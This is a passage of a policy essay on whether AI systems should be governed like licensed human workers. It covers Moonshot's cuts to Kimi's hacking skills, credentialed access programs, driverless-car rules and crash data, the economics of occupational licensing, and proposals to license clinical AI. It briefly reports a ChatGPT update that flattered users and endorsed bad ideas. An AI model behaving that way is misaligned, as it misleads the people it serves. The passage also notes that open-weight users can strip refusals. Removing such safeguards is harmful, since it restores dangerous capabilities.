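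In October 2026 China proposed export controls on specific dangerous AI functions. The draft would ban exports of AI technology that generates malware and restrict exports of AI tools that find software flaws, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Chinese companies could still develop these tools at home.

### Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro

A week after China published that draft, the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced that it had deliberately made its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, worse at hacking. Moonshot releases its models' weights, the files that let anyone run and modify a model on their own computers. It promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to publish the new model's weights by November 4.

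During development, Moonshot noticed that the model's ability to exploit software flaws kept rising with more training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the company traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practices tasks and improves from the results. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks, then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in widely used programs such as the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The model received the program and a short hint and had three attempts to build a working attack.

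| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3 percent |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0 percent |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7 percent |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5 percent |

The figures for the two other models come from Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Cutting Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills doubled the share of tasks it failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but it still solved more than twice as many as Kimi K3. An attacker with a hundred similar flaws to try would get about 81 working attacks from it, compared with about 90 from the uncut model.

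The cuts make sense given Moonshot's goal of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Without them, K3.1 Pro would have beaten DeepSeek's model on this test, but the released version scored lower. Moonshot also said it was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Moonshot is therefore using a relative threshold, which rises whenever a competitor releases something stronger. If every developer of open models did the same, each could justify its release by pointing to another, and hacking ability would keep spreading a few months behind the leaders. A fixed threshold would avoid that, and a model that solves four out of five of these tasks might well count as High under OpenAI's definition.

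Moonshot defends gradual spread because open models also help organizations find and fix flaws in their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review. The cuts reduce this benefit too, since defenders download the same weights as attackers.

The company also had fewer options than OpenAI. It can monitor people who use Kimi through its own website, but not those who run the weights themselves. People who run the weights can remove the model's refusals and, given the data and computing power, train some of the missing skills back in. When NIST, the American standards agency, evaluated the earlier Kimi K3, it switched off the safeguards on American closed models to compare what the models themselves could do. Any skilled user can get close to what an open model can do without safeguards.

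### Credentials that admit the user

A company that keeps control of its model can give some users more help than others. A hospital's security engineer who has just learned of a flaw may need to know whether an attack would work on the hospital's servers. A criminal might ask the same question, which is a good reason for a general chatbot to hold back. If the company knows who the engineer is, it can let the model answer.

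In February 2026, OpenAI started a program for this called Trusted Access for Cyber. Individuals can verify their identity, and companies can apply for their teams, to have OpenAI's models refuse them less often on security work. For biology, OpenAI announced a special access program in 2025 for vetted institutions in areas such as biodefense, and considered each applicant's purpose and safety controls. Anthropic was more restrictive in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills. It withheld the model from the public and gave it to selected organizations that maintain important software, so they could find and repair flaws first.

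OpenAI's usage policy also allows exceptions for particular partners. The company considers who the partner is, what it plans to do and what safeguards apply, and each exception covers only that partner and use. This resembles function-specific authorization, except that a company grants it and the evidence is mainly about the partner.

In these programs, a credential gives the user access to a dangerous product without adding limits to the product itself, just as a certificate lets a farmer buy a restricted pesticide. Unlike licensed sign-off, this approach does not require anyone to approve each of the model's answers. It suits security and biology, where the same knowledge serves both defense and attack, better than it suits questions about an eviction notice, where the person who most needs the answer has no credential.

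Existing licenses are of limited use in deciding whom to admit. A virologist may already have federal clearance for a listed pathogen, which is good evidence that the government found no obvious security risk. But the United States has no general license for security researchers, so the companies have to judge identity, employer and track record themselves. An independent researcher or a hospital technician in Kenya may have more trouble passing than an employee of a large American firm, though all three may defend systems that attackers target. A rejected applicant also has no right to the kind of hearing a state licensing board would normally provide.

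Verification can also admit the wrong person, because attackers steal accounts and insiders can have bad intentions. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist with authorized access to anthrax, had sent the letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before any trial, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to determine where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, he would have passed a credential check. OpenAI therefore still prohibits verified security users from creating malware or testing systems without permission, and it keeps monitoring their activity.

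## Automated driving, where the system is authorized instead of the driver

By July 2026, anyone could hail a driverless car in more than ten American cities, according to the robotaxi company Waymo. States made this possible by authorizing the system, or the company that runs it, without requiring anyone to hold a driver's license. The counterfactual-human test would keep these cars off the road, because a person who drives without a license breaks the law. An ordinary driver's license isn't a professional license, but truckers need a commercial one to do their job, and Texas has dropped that requirement for automated trucks too.

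### Texas and California

In 2017 Texas kept its license requirement, but an automated driving system was "considered to be licensed" while it drove, even though nobody had tested it. The system's owner counted as the operator for traffic offenses. Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, from 2025, ended that treatment and made the system itself the operator. The vehicle now needs neither a licensed human nor an ordinary or commercial license while the system is driving.

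Software cannot pay a fine, so citations go to the company that holds the state's authorization or, for a vehicle outside the authorization program, to the owner. A family that buys a self-driving car could therefore get a ticket for a turn that a company's software made.

A company needs the authorization to carry passengers or freight commercially without a human driver. It must state that its vehicles are insured, meet federal standards, and can obey traffic law and stop safely if the system fails. According to Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, it must also certify that it has given the state a plan for emergency crews. The department must approve any application that meets these requirements, and the law does not require crash rates or test miles. Texas relies more on its power to suspend or restrict the authorization later, which the department can do if a vehicle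 is unsafe and endangers the public, after giving the company time to fix the problem.

California requires more before vehicles go into service. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules adopted in April 2026 that require a company to test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying to operate commercially. Each testing phase must cover 50,000 miles for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks. The company must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument that its vehicles, software and operations are safe.

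The test miles alone are weak evidence of safety, so most of the evidence has to come from the safety case. Waymo estimates that human drivers in the areas it serves are in an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles. A car exactly as safe as those drivers would have an 83 percent chance of completing 50,000 miles without an injury crash, but a car three times as dangerous would still have a 57 percent chance.

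California has also changed what happens when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn and found no driver to ticket. Since July 1, 2026, officers have been able to issue a "notice of AV noncompliance" to the company (Miami Herald, 2026). The company must forward the notice to the state within 72 hours (24 in some cases) or risk losing its permit, according to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance* (2026). The notice is more like a complaint to a licensing board than a traffic ticket. When public safety requires it, the DMV can limit a company's fleet size, service area or speed, or the weather in which its cars operate.

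### Britain's careful and competent driver

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle passes the "self-driving test" if its maker designed it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). Section 2 of the act, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the government to publish the principles it will use to judge safety. The principles must aim to make authorized vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and the roads safer than they would be without such vehicles.

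Like the counterfactual-human test, the British standard compares the system with a human, but it compares performance instead of credentials. A developer can meet it by building a system that drives as well as a good driver, whereas no change to the software affects whether a person would need a license to drive. The wording is close to that of the British offense of careless driving, which means driving below what would be expected of a "competent and careful driver", so Parliament borrowed from the rules on how people must drive instead of the licensing rules.

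The standard is demanding because it is higher than average human driving, which includes driving while drunk, tired or looking at a phone. It is also hard to measure, because governments estimate the total miles people drive but nobody knows how many of those miles are driven carefully. Waymo has compared its system with a model of an unimpaired, attentive driver in particular road conflicts, but says it cannot readily calculate a crash rate for such drivers without mileage figures for them, which do not exist.

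The UK government still has to settle how it will apply the standard. It collected evidence in the summer of 2025 and then consulted on a draft (*Automated Vehicles*). It planned to consult further so that the detailed regulations could follow by the second half of 2027 (*Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*). Under the act, a company is responsible for how each authorized vehicle drives. If nobody on board has to be ready to take over, a separate operator must keep the vehicle roadworthy and respond to breakdowns.

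### What the crash data show

Waymo publishes the most detailed figures. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
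|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95 percent lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82 percent lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82 percent lower |
| Airbag deployed in the vehicle itself | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95 percent lower |

The first row represents about three serious crashes, compared with an expected 58 for human drivers. The biggest improvement was at intersections, where Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles instead of an expected 404. Rear-end injury crashes fell by only about half, probably because a car can do little about a driver who hits it from behind.

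The human benchmark comes from police reports and estimates of miles driven. Waymo adjusts it for the neighborhoods where its cars drive most, since busy areas have more crashes. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that are not reported to police. Waymo's improvement over the benchmark is just as large for airbag crashes, which get no such correction, so underreporting adjustments cannot explain most of the result.

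An independent study found a smaller but still large difference. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by auto insurers, examined crashes from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver. Federal rules required companies to report even trivial contact, such as a car scraping its underside on a driveway, so the researchers counted only crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police. The institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 64 such crashes, 68 percent fewer per mile than human drivers had. The rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

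The Waymo and IIHS results differ most in Austin. Waymo reports 84 percent fewer injury crashes there than human drivers had, while IIHS found 4 percent more reportable crashes of all kinds, though from a small sample. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes, and IIHS found 35 percent fewer reportable crashes. The two sources count different crashes over different periods, and Waymo's adjustment for busy neighborhoods may also widen the gap.

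Some criticisms concern where and when the cars drive. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that Waymo's cars drive only on city streets the company has already mapped. Waymo leaves freeways out of the comparison because it has few miles on them, and its five areas get little snow. It also cannot adjust for the time of day, although human crash rates are higher late at night.

Human drivers use older cars with fewer safety features, but this explains little of the difference in injury claims. The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared insurance claims over 25 million miles and found that Waymo's injury claims were 92 percent lower than those for all human-driven vehicles and 90 percent lower than those for recent models. Like the earlier evidence, this study was partly Waymo's own work.

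None of these figures show that driverless cars in general are safe. Companies had to report crashes to the federal government but not their mileage, and only Waymo volunteered it. IIHS found 50 reportable crashes involving Cruise and 10 involving Zoox, two other robotaxi companies, but could not calculate a crash rate for either. California's new rules require companies to report mileage, which should let researchers make the same comparison for Waymo's competitors there.

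### How many miles it takes to measure a rare harm

Deaths are too rare for Waymo to have compared them separately. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper by the RAND researchers Kalra and Paddock, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it was no deadlier than human drivers. They used the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

Suppose a fleet causes r deaths per mile on average. By the Poisson formula, which describes how often rare, independent events occur, the chance that it drives n miles without a death is

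e^(−rn)

If the fleet were exactly as deadly as human drivers, a short record without deaths would be unremarkable. The record becomes good evidence when a fleet that deadly would have had only a 5 percent chance of achieving it:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3.0 and n ≈ 3.0 ÷ r

With r at 1.09 per 100 million miles, n is about 275 million miles. By the same shortcut, three divided by the rate, Utah's first 250 prescription renewals could not rule out a serious error in about one of every 80 renewals.

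The American road death rate rose after 2013 but has since fallen back to about the same level. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026), from the federal road safety agency NHTSA, puts the 2025 rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, which requires 272 million miles. The rate for the first quarter of 2026 was 0.99, which would require 303 million, but winter rates are usually lower than the annual average. The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* (2026) gives a separate estimate of 1.12, which would require about 267 million.

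Waymo has driven almost exactly that far, but at least two people have died in crashes involving its cars since January 2025. Each death counted increases the distance a fleet needs to drive. Another driver appears to have caused the first crash, in San Francisco, by speeding into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. In the second, in Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo.

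| Deaths in the fleet's crashes | Miles needed to show, with 95 percent confidence, a rate below 1.10 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 272 million |
| 1 | 431 million |
| 2 | 572 million |
| 5 | 956 million |
| 10 | 1.54 billion |

This comparison is somewhat unfair to Waymo. When two human drivers collide and one dies, the national rate counts one death against the miles of both cars, but a death in a collision between a human driver and a Waymo counts against Waymo's miles alone. The national rate also includes freeways, rural roads and motorcycles. A fair test would use the rate at which ordinary cars are involved in fatal crashes on the same streets, which would change the required distance.

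Showing that a fleet is no worse than human drivers is also the easiest task. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a death rate to within 20 percent requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 400 years. Waymo, which now drives roughly 50 million miles a quarter, would need more than 40 years. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates, which it puts at 5 to 30 billion miles across three organizations, relied on a bell curve that is inaccurate when crashes are few. It proposes a method for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes, which can avoid that error but still has few deaths to work with.

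It would take even longer to show that a fleet meets the British standard of a careful and competent driver, who is safer than the average driver. Britain has about half as many road deaths per mile as the United States, so a fleet there would have to drive about 600 million miles without a death just to show that it matches the average driver.

Regulators can instead measure harms that happen more often than deaths. A fleet that drove about 800,000 miles without an injury crash could show that its rate of such crashes was no worse than the human rate in Waymo's areas. Fewer injuries probably mean fewer deaths, but software could have a rare fault that kills people in situations a human would handle easily. Waymo has also simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Its system avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other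 driver. This is useful evidence about known dangers, but simulating past human crashes cannot reveal new kinds of failure.

Developers also keep changing the software. Waymo's 271 million miles combine many versions, and the newest version has driven only some of those miles. Requiring a full death-free record for each version would prevent any company from releasing an update, but regulators who accept the combined record have to trust the company's own checks on what it changed.

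### Why this was possible for driving

Driving produces evidence quickly because people drive constantly and the failures are visible. A crash leaves a damaged car, an injured person or a police report, whereas a tenant who loses a good case because of a chatbot's advice may never learn that the advice was to blame. Researchers also had a baseline because states had counted human crashes and miles for decades, while Utah's regulators had none for prescription renewals.

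Robotaxis also differ from human drivers in that one company is responsible for a whole fleet. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its technology. Unlike suspending one person's license, suspending a permit takes every car with the same fault off the road. It also prevents many trips that would have gone well, so regulators need good evidence and the power to impose smaller restrictions.

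Most of this evidence came after states had already allowed driverless cars. Texas passed its first law in 2017, three years before Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix. States let small fleets onto the road without proof that they were safer than human drivers, and other road users bore the risk while the fleets accumulated miles. Kalra and Paddock had concluded that test drives could never establish in advance whether the cars were safer, and recommended regulations that could change as evidence came in. California's staged permits follow that approach more closely than Texas's authorization, which requires no new evidence as a fleet grows.

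### Where people still need a license

Most cars with automated features still need a licensed driver. Systems such as Ford's BlueCruise require the driver to watch the road at all times, and IIHS warns that many drivers trust them too much. A few systems are more advanced and let the driver look away in certain conditions, but someone must stay in the driver's seat, ready to take over.

Robotaxi companies also employ people who help from a distance. A remote driver steers the car, while a remote assistant gives the system information, for instance about a confusing road closure. California's new rules set licensing and training requirements for remote personnel. A license makes sense for someone who steers. For an assistant, it would be more useful to test how well they understand a scene through the car's cameras, which a driving exam does not cover.

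Trucking is the closest parallel to other professions. California opened its roads to heavy automated trucks in April 2026 but kept state and federal commercial vehicle requirements in place. Texas exempts automated trucks from any commercial rule that could reasonably apply only to a human driver. A company there can run a driverless truck once the state accepts its paperwork, although a human trucker must still pass the tests for a commercial license. The evidence for allowing driverless trucks is much weaker than for robotaxis, because Waymo's record comes from passenger cars on city streets, and a loaded truck on a highway can weigh 80,000 pounds.

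## How closely licensing follows danger and skill

Around 1990, federal law required states to license truck drivers and nursing assistants in long-term care if they did not already do so. Lifting a frail patient did not become more dangerous, but in the newly licensing states, a robot that did it would have gone from unrestricted to restricted under the counterfactual-human test.

The test assumes that states license work that is dangerous in unskilled hands and leave harmless work alone, and that the licenses keep out people who would do the work badly. Economists have studied both assumptions, and the evidence on the first is clearer.

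### Which occupations states license

*The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2025, revised June 2026) uses a database of licensing laws for more than 250 occupations from 1870 to 2020. The share of Americans who work in licensed occupations rose from about 6 percent in 1950 to more than 20 percent in 2020.

The researchers measured danger using a federal survey of what different jobs involve. They scored each occupation on criticality (mainly how serious a mistake would be and how freely the worker makes decisions), complexity and contact with the public. Workers may call a job risky partly because it requires a license, so the researchers predicted the scores from written descriptions of each job's tasks.

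All three scores predict regulation. In 2020, a given state was about 7 percentage points more likely to regulate an occupation that was one standard deviation more critical or more complex, and 9 points more likely to regulate one with that much more public contact. States also tended to regulate the riskier occupations earlier. Together the three scores explain nearly half of the differences between occupations in how many workers hold a license. Licensing therefore follows danger much better than chance would, but other factors explain the rest of the differences.

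The original survey scores for four occupations, in standard deviations from the average, show both the fit and the exceptions.

| Occupation | Criticality | Complexity | Contact with the public | Where a license is necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 2.35 | 2.12 | 2.31 | Every state |
| Plumber | 0.11 | −0.49 | −0.17 | Most states |
| Barber | −0.30 | −1.60 | 1.62 | Every state |
| Economist | −0.58 | 1.26 | −1.53 | Nowhere |

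Under the counterfactual-human test, a machine could not cut hair, but an AI could advise a central bank on interest rates.

Some of the exceptions come from lobbying. Carollo and colleagues studied nine large occupations, including doctors, lawyers and real estate brokers, and found that the chance of a state regulating one of them rose by more than 20 percentage points within five years after practitioners founded a state association. Occupations that faced more competition from immigrants during the great wave of European immigration were also more likely to become regulated. Public-safety and private motives often coexist, and Conversable Economist compares the result to the alliance of Baptists and bootleggers, who both supported laws against alcohol, the Baptists on moral grounds and the bootleggers because the laws kept their business profitable.

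The test would give professions a new reason to lobby for licensing, because any new requirement would exclude software as well as unlicensed people. If workers respond to AI as they did to immigration, the list of licensed tasks could grow fastest where AI competes most with workers, regardless of how dangerous those tasks are.

The list also rarely shrinks. States permanently repealed fewer than 5 percent of the policies in the database, and many of those covered jobs that had nearly disappeared, such as horseshoeing and watchmaking. States usually regulate new occupations only after they become established. An AI rule based on the list would therefore include old restrictions and be late to cover new dangers. It would also miss hacking and biological design, which nobody licenses.

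Even if licenses were required for exactly the dangerous occupations, licensing would not be enough to decide which tasks an AI system may do, because one license can cover both brain surgery and telling a patient that his cold does not need antibiotics.

### Licensed in one state but not the next

More than 1,100 occupations require a license in at least one state, according to a count cited in *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020). They include electricians, but also interior designers and people who shampoo hair in salons. A 2015 White House report estimated that fewer than 60 occupations were regulated in all 50 states, so roughly a thousand were open to anyone in some states and restricted in others.

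Those counts treat narrow specialties as separate occupations. Carollo and colleagues use broader categories and find less variation, though still a lot. In 2020 the 48 mainland states had 6,173 licensing policies covering 180 occupations, about 71 percent of the 8,640 there would have been if every state had licensed all 180.

States that agree an occupation needs a license may still disagree about how much training to require. According to older figures from the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Occupational Licensing*, Iowa required 2,100 hours of training for barbers and New Hampshire required 800.

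Much of this variation has little to do with risk. About a quarter of the occupations were first regulated in California, New York or Texas, and other states tend to copy their neighbors. Between 1870 and 1940, a state was more than twice as likely to regulate an occupation in a given year if all its neighbors had done so. Since 1980, states have been more likely to add regulations under Democratic control and less likely under Republican control. The United States licenses considerably more of its workers than Sweden, France, Italy or Britain, but fewer than Germany or Japan, according to figures from the economists Jonathan Hartley and Morris Kleiner, reproduced by Conversable Economist.

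A company that offers one chatbot nationwide would have to find out where each user is and apply that state's list, or apply the strictest list to everyone. The second option is simpler, but it would let one state's unusual license limit what people in the other 49 can ask.

### Midwives and maternal deaths

Some of the best evidence that licensing can save lives comes from childbirth a century ago. Between 1900 and 1940, 22 states began to license midwives. In *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020) compared the change in maternal deaths in states that adopted a law with the change elsewhere, and found that licensing reduced deaths by 7 to 8 percent. Early in that period about 700 mothers died per 100,000 births, so the reduction amounts to roughly 50 lives per 100,000 births.

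The setting makes the result fairly convincing. Most women gave birth at home with one attendant, so a death could be linked to that person's work, which is rarely possible in a modern hospital. The researchers also checked whether the laws had merely coincided with better hygiene. If so, deaths from sepsis and tetanus unrelated to childbirth should also have fallen, but the researchers found no sign that they did.

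But the history does not show that a more demanding credential meant safer care. By 1900 most states already licensed doctors. Doctors led the campaign against midwives, whom they blamed for childbed fever, and some wanted to abolish midwifery. Studies from the time found that mothers died more often when a doctor attended them than when a trained midwife did. Doctors used forceps too freely and carried infections from their other patients.

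In recent decades, midwife licensing has given women more choice, whereas the early laws restricted a trade that had been open to anyone. Kiser examined births from 1989 to 2021 and found that home births rose by 20 to 30 percent when states began to license midwives who are not nurses, with little evidence of any effect on the health of mothers or babies.

### Home repairs and emergency rooms

Farronato and colleagues studied more than a million requests on an online platform where customers seek quotes for work such as painting and renovation. Professionals could upload proof of a license, which the platform took a few days to verify before displaying a badge. The delay was effectively random, so the researchers could compare the same professional just before and just after the badge appeared. The badge made no detectable difference to the chance of being hired, while a first customer review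 raised it noticeably. In a separate survey of people who had recently bought home services, fewer than 1 percent named licensing among their top three reasons for choosing someone.

Customers might ignore licenses because they assume everyone has one, so the researchers also compared states with strict and lenient requirements. States with stricter rules had fewer bids and higher prices, but not better ratings or more customers returning to the platform. In the 2024 published version, Farronato and colleagues also report some evidence that customers treat reviews and licenses as substitutes.

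Evidence from medicine is more favorable to professional training. In December 2016 the Veterans Health Administration let nurse practitioners, who are nurses with advanced training, treat patients without a physician's supervision. *The Productivity of Professions* (Chan and Chen, 2022) compares nurse practitioners with physicians using 1.1 million visits to the agency's emergency departments. Because departments gave nurse practitioners the healthier patients, the researchers compared patients who came to the same department at similar times but when different numbers of nurse practitioners were on duty, which affected who treated them.

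Patients of nurse practitioners stayed 11 percent longer, and their care cost 7 percent more. Their rate of preventable hospital stays in the next 30 days was 20 percent higher. The study found no clear difference in deaths. The gaps in length of stay and cost were smaller for simpler cases.

Performance varied more within each profession than between the two. A randomly chosen nurse practitioner performs better than a randomly chosen physician 38 percent of the time. Both groups hold licenses, so the study cannot show what would happen without licensing. It does show that a boundary between two licenses can be right on average, especially for hard cases, and still be a poor guide to who will do the job well.

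### What the studies add up to

In a review in the Journal of Economic Perspectives, summarized in Taylor (2026), *Winter 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives Freely Available Online*, Janna Johnson concludes that the costs of licensing exceed its benefits in at least some cases. She also warns that poor data and widely varying rules limit how far the research can guide reform. Miron (2026), in *Freeing Workers to Work*, goes further, writing that the evidence does not support the claim that licensing keeps out low-quality providers. That is too sweeping, given what happened when states licensed midwives. Most studies find little or no benefit, but there are other exceptions. *Appendix C*, a list of studies from the Institute for Justice, which campaigns against many licensing laws, includes one that found a positive effect on consumer complaints about real estate brokers.

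Defenders of licensing can fairly reply that most studies could not have detected the harms that matter most. A homeowner may give an electrician five stars and have a fire three years later. Suppose a license halves the rate of serious accidents, from two in 10,000 jobs to one. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that, a study would need about 235,000 jobs with the license and as many without, plus reliable records of the accidents. Farronato and colleagues acknowledge that their data may miss rare but serious mistakes and dangers customers cannot see.

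Many studies also compare strict licensing with lenient licensing. Even if an extra 500 hours of training makes no difference to quality, the first 500 might still be essential. The early midwifery laws are unusual because midwifery was unregulated before them, which makes them better evidence on whether a license should exist.

In *What Could Justify Occupational Licensing Requirements?*, Frye finds serious problems with most defenses of licensing but accepts one for some professions, where having no minimum quality would have unacceptable social effects. That defense is far stronger for surgery than for interior design. Weak data can't justify every license, because a rule whose effects are poorly measured could as easily be useless as valuable.

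Carollo and colleagues cite research by Morris Kleiner and Evan Soltas that found licensing does more good, on balance, in occupations that many states license. This suggests a narrower test for AI that uses only the licenses nearly every state requires. That test would drop many of the odd cases, though it would still include barbers.

### What changes when the worker is software

Even a license that fits human work well may be too strict or too lenient for software.

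A mistake can reach far more people when an AI system makes it. If one patient in a hundred takes a certain pair of drugs, a doctor with 2,000 patients who wrongly thinks the pair is safe endangers 20 of them, while a chatbot that makes the same mistake for a million users endangers 10,000. In 2016 British authorities warned that a heart-risk calculator in the records software of more than 2,000 medical practices had given some patients wrong scores, in some cases since 2009. Second opinions also help less with AI, because two copies of a model tend to make the same mistake, while two doctors often make different ones. AI systems therefore need a stricter threshold than humans wherever errors are serious, sometimes even for acts that need no license. The law lets anyone tell a friend which drugs are safe together partly because a friend's mistake doesn't spread far.

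Updates are another reason to be stricter with AI systems, mainly about how long a permission lasts. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users and endorse bad ideas. The company's tests had looked good, but it began withdrawing the update three days later. People usually change more slowly. A 2017 study by Yusuke Tsugawa and colleagues found that 12.1 percent of older hospital patients died within 30 days when their doctor was 60 or over, compared with 10.8 percent when the doctor was under 40. The study found no such difference among doctors who treated many patients. Software therefore needs new tests after each substantial change.

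Software can also be excellent at one task and poor at a similar one. In a 2023 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, management consultants produced better work with GPT-4 on a range of tasks. On one task, chosen because it was just beyond the model's ability, consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who worked without it. Newer models can do much more, but their skills are still uneven. Limits on AI systems should be looser than those on people for tasks at which a system has proved reliable, and stricter for similar tasks that a licensed person could simply take on.

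Professionals have a reason to refuse harmful requests because they can lose their licenses. A doctor who prescribes opioids to anyone who asks, for example, can lose a career that took more than a decade to build. A chatbot has no career to lose, and training it to please users may make it less likely to refuse. This is a reason to set a stricter threshold for AI, but a weak one, because boards seldom impose serious discipline. Public Citizen, a consumer group, found that from 2017 to 2019 even the most active state medical board took serious action against only about 2.3 doctors per 1,000 each year. The legal scholar Rebecca Allensworth argues that licensing boards keep bad workers in their jobs, according to Freakonomics Radio's *Is Professional Licensing a Racket?*. Large penalties for the developer could replace much of the deterrent that the risk of losing a license provides.

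Complete records of an AI system's conversations are a reason to set looser limits for it than for human professionals. States screen professionals in advance partly because nobody can watch them work. Farronato and colleagues cite an argument by the economists Milton Friedman and Carl Shapiro that good feedback about past work reduces the need for such screening. An auditor could search a million logged conversations for one dangerous answer, which no medical board could do with a million appointments. But as with Utah's renewals, transcripts do not show what happened to the user afterward. Conversations about health or legal trouble are also private, and open models may leave no records.

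The speed with which AI systems can be corrected is also a reason to set looser thresholds for them, as long as the harm is reversible. The Hungarian doctor Ignaz Semmelweis showed in 1847 that hand-washing greatly reduced deaths from childbed fever, yet in the early 1900s doctors were still spreading the disease, and it was the leading cause of maternal death in the United States. A profession's members have to be persuaded one by one to change their habits, whereas a company can correct a hosted model for all its users in a day. But the company first has to learn of the mistake, and some of the British heart-risk scores had been wrong for about seven years.

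## Deciding by what a system has been shown to do

Human licensing requirements are a poor guide to what a program can do, so a regulator could look at the program's own results instead. The most detailed proposals come from medicine. A regulator could license an AI system much as a state licenses a doctor, after exams and a supervised period. Or it could authorize a single function, such as detecting one eye disease, based on evidence about that function alone. Either way, someone has to find tests that predict how the system will perform with real patients and decide what to compare it with.

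### Licensing the system as a practitioner

*Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra, 2025), an article in JAMA Internal Medicine, proposes a new kind of license for clinical AI. The FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow tasks. A generative model can do many tasks. One company may build it, another adapt it to medicine and a third add plug-ins, so no single company is clearly answerable for the result. The precedent is the licensing of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who do some work on their own and some under supervision. Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, lists the parallels.

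| Stage | Human clinician | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Before the license | Degree, board exams and supervised training | Tests of defined skills, then a supervised pilot at an accredited health system |
| Scope of practice | Approved services, patients and degree of independence | The same, plus guidance on how clinicians should supervise each function |
| Permission to work in a hospital | The hospital grants privileges and can suspend them | A hospital committee chooses which licensed functions to allow and can switch the system off |
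| Afterward | Continuing education and periodic tests | A yearly retest on updated questions, plus reports on clinical results |
| Discipline | The board can fine, suspend or revoke | The board can require a fix, impose probation, suspend or revoke, and keeps a public list of disciplined systems |

A system could earn this license by performing well, which no existing professional license allows.

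In April 2026 Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a more specific version in JAMA, for systems that act without supervision. Bergman explained to Penn LDI how it would work in a rural clinic that has lost its doctors. The AI would first have to score at least as high as the median recent human candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam, and on any relevant specialty exams. It would then see a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its cases. If it did well, it would get a license for that setting, perhaps to take histories and recommend next steps but not to prescribe. The license would expire after a year or two.

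The exam would probably screen out very few systems. Nica, Istrate and Povoa (2026), in *Passing is not entrusting*, point out that language models already pass medical licensing exams, and that giving the right answer is different from exercising judgment while responsible for a patient. Written exams work for people partly because someone who can answer hundreds of questions about heart failure has usually also learned to recognize a patient who is getting worse. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* argues that AI breaks this link between output that looks competent and real competence. Most of the screening would therefore have to happen during the supervised period, and a few hundred patients would reveal only the common errors.

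It is also unclear who would run the system. Bressman and his co-authors would ideally create a federal digital licensing board, but they would let the FDA do the testing, so that developers need not apply to 50 states, and leave discipline to state medical boards. Bergman wants Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, fund it with developer fees and make its certification binding on the states. In *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an editorial published alongside the first proposal, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye doubt that anyone can easily assemble the expertise that medical boards have for judging doctors, and they expect some central regulation would still be necessary. Utah's prescription trial, which began with no doctor among its overseers, supports their doubt about expertise.

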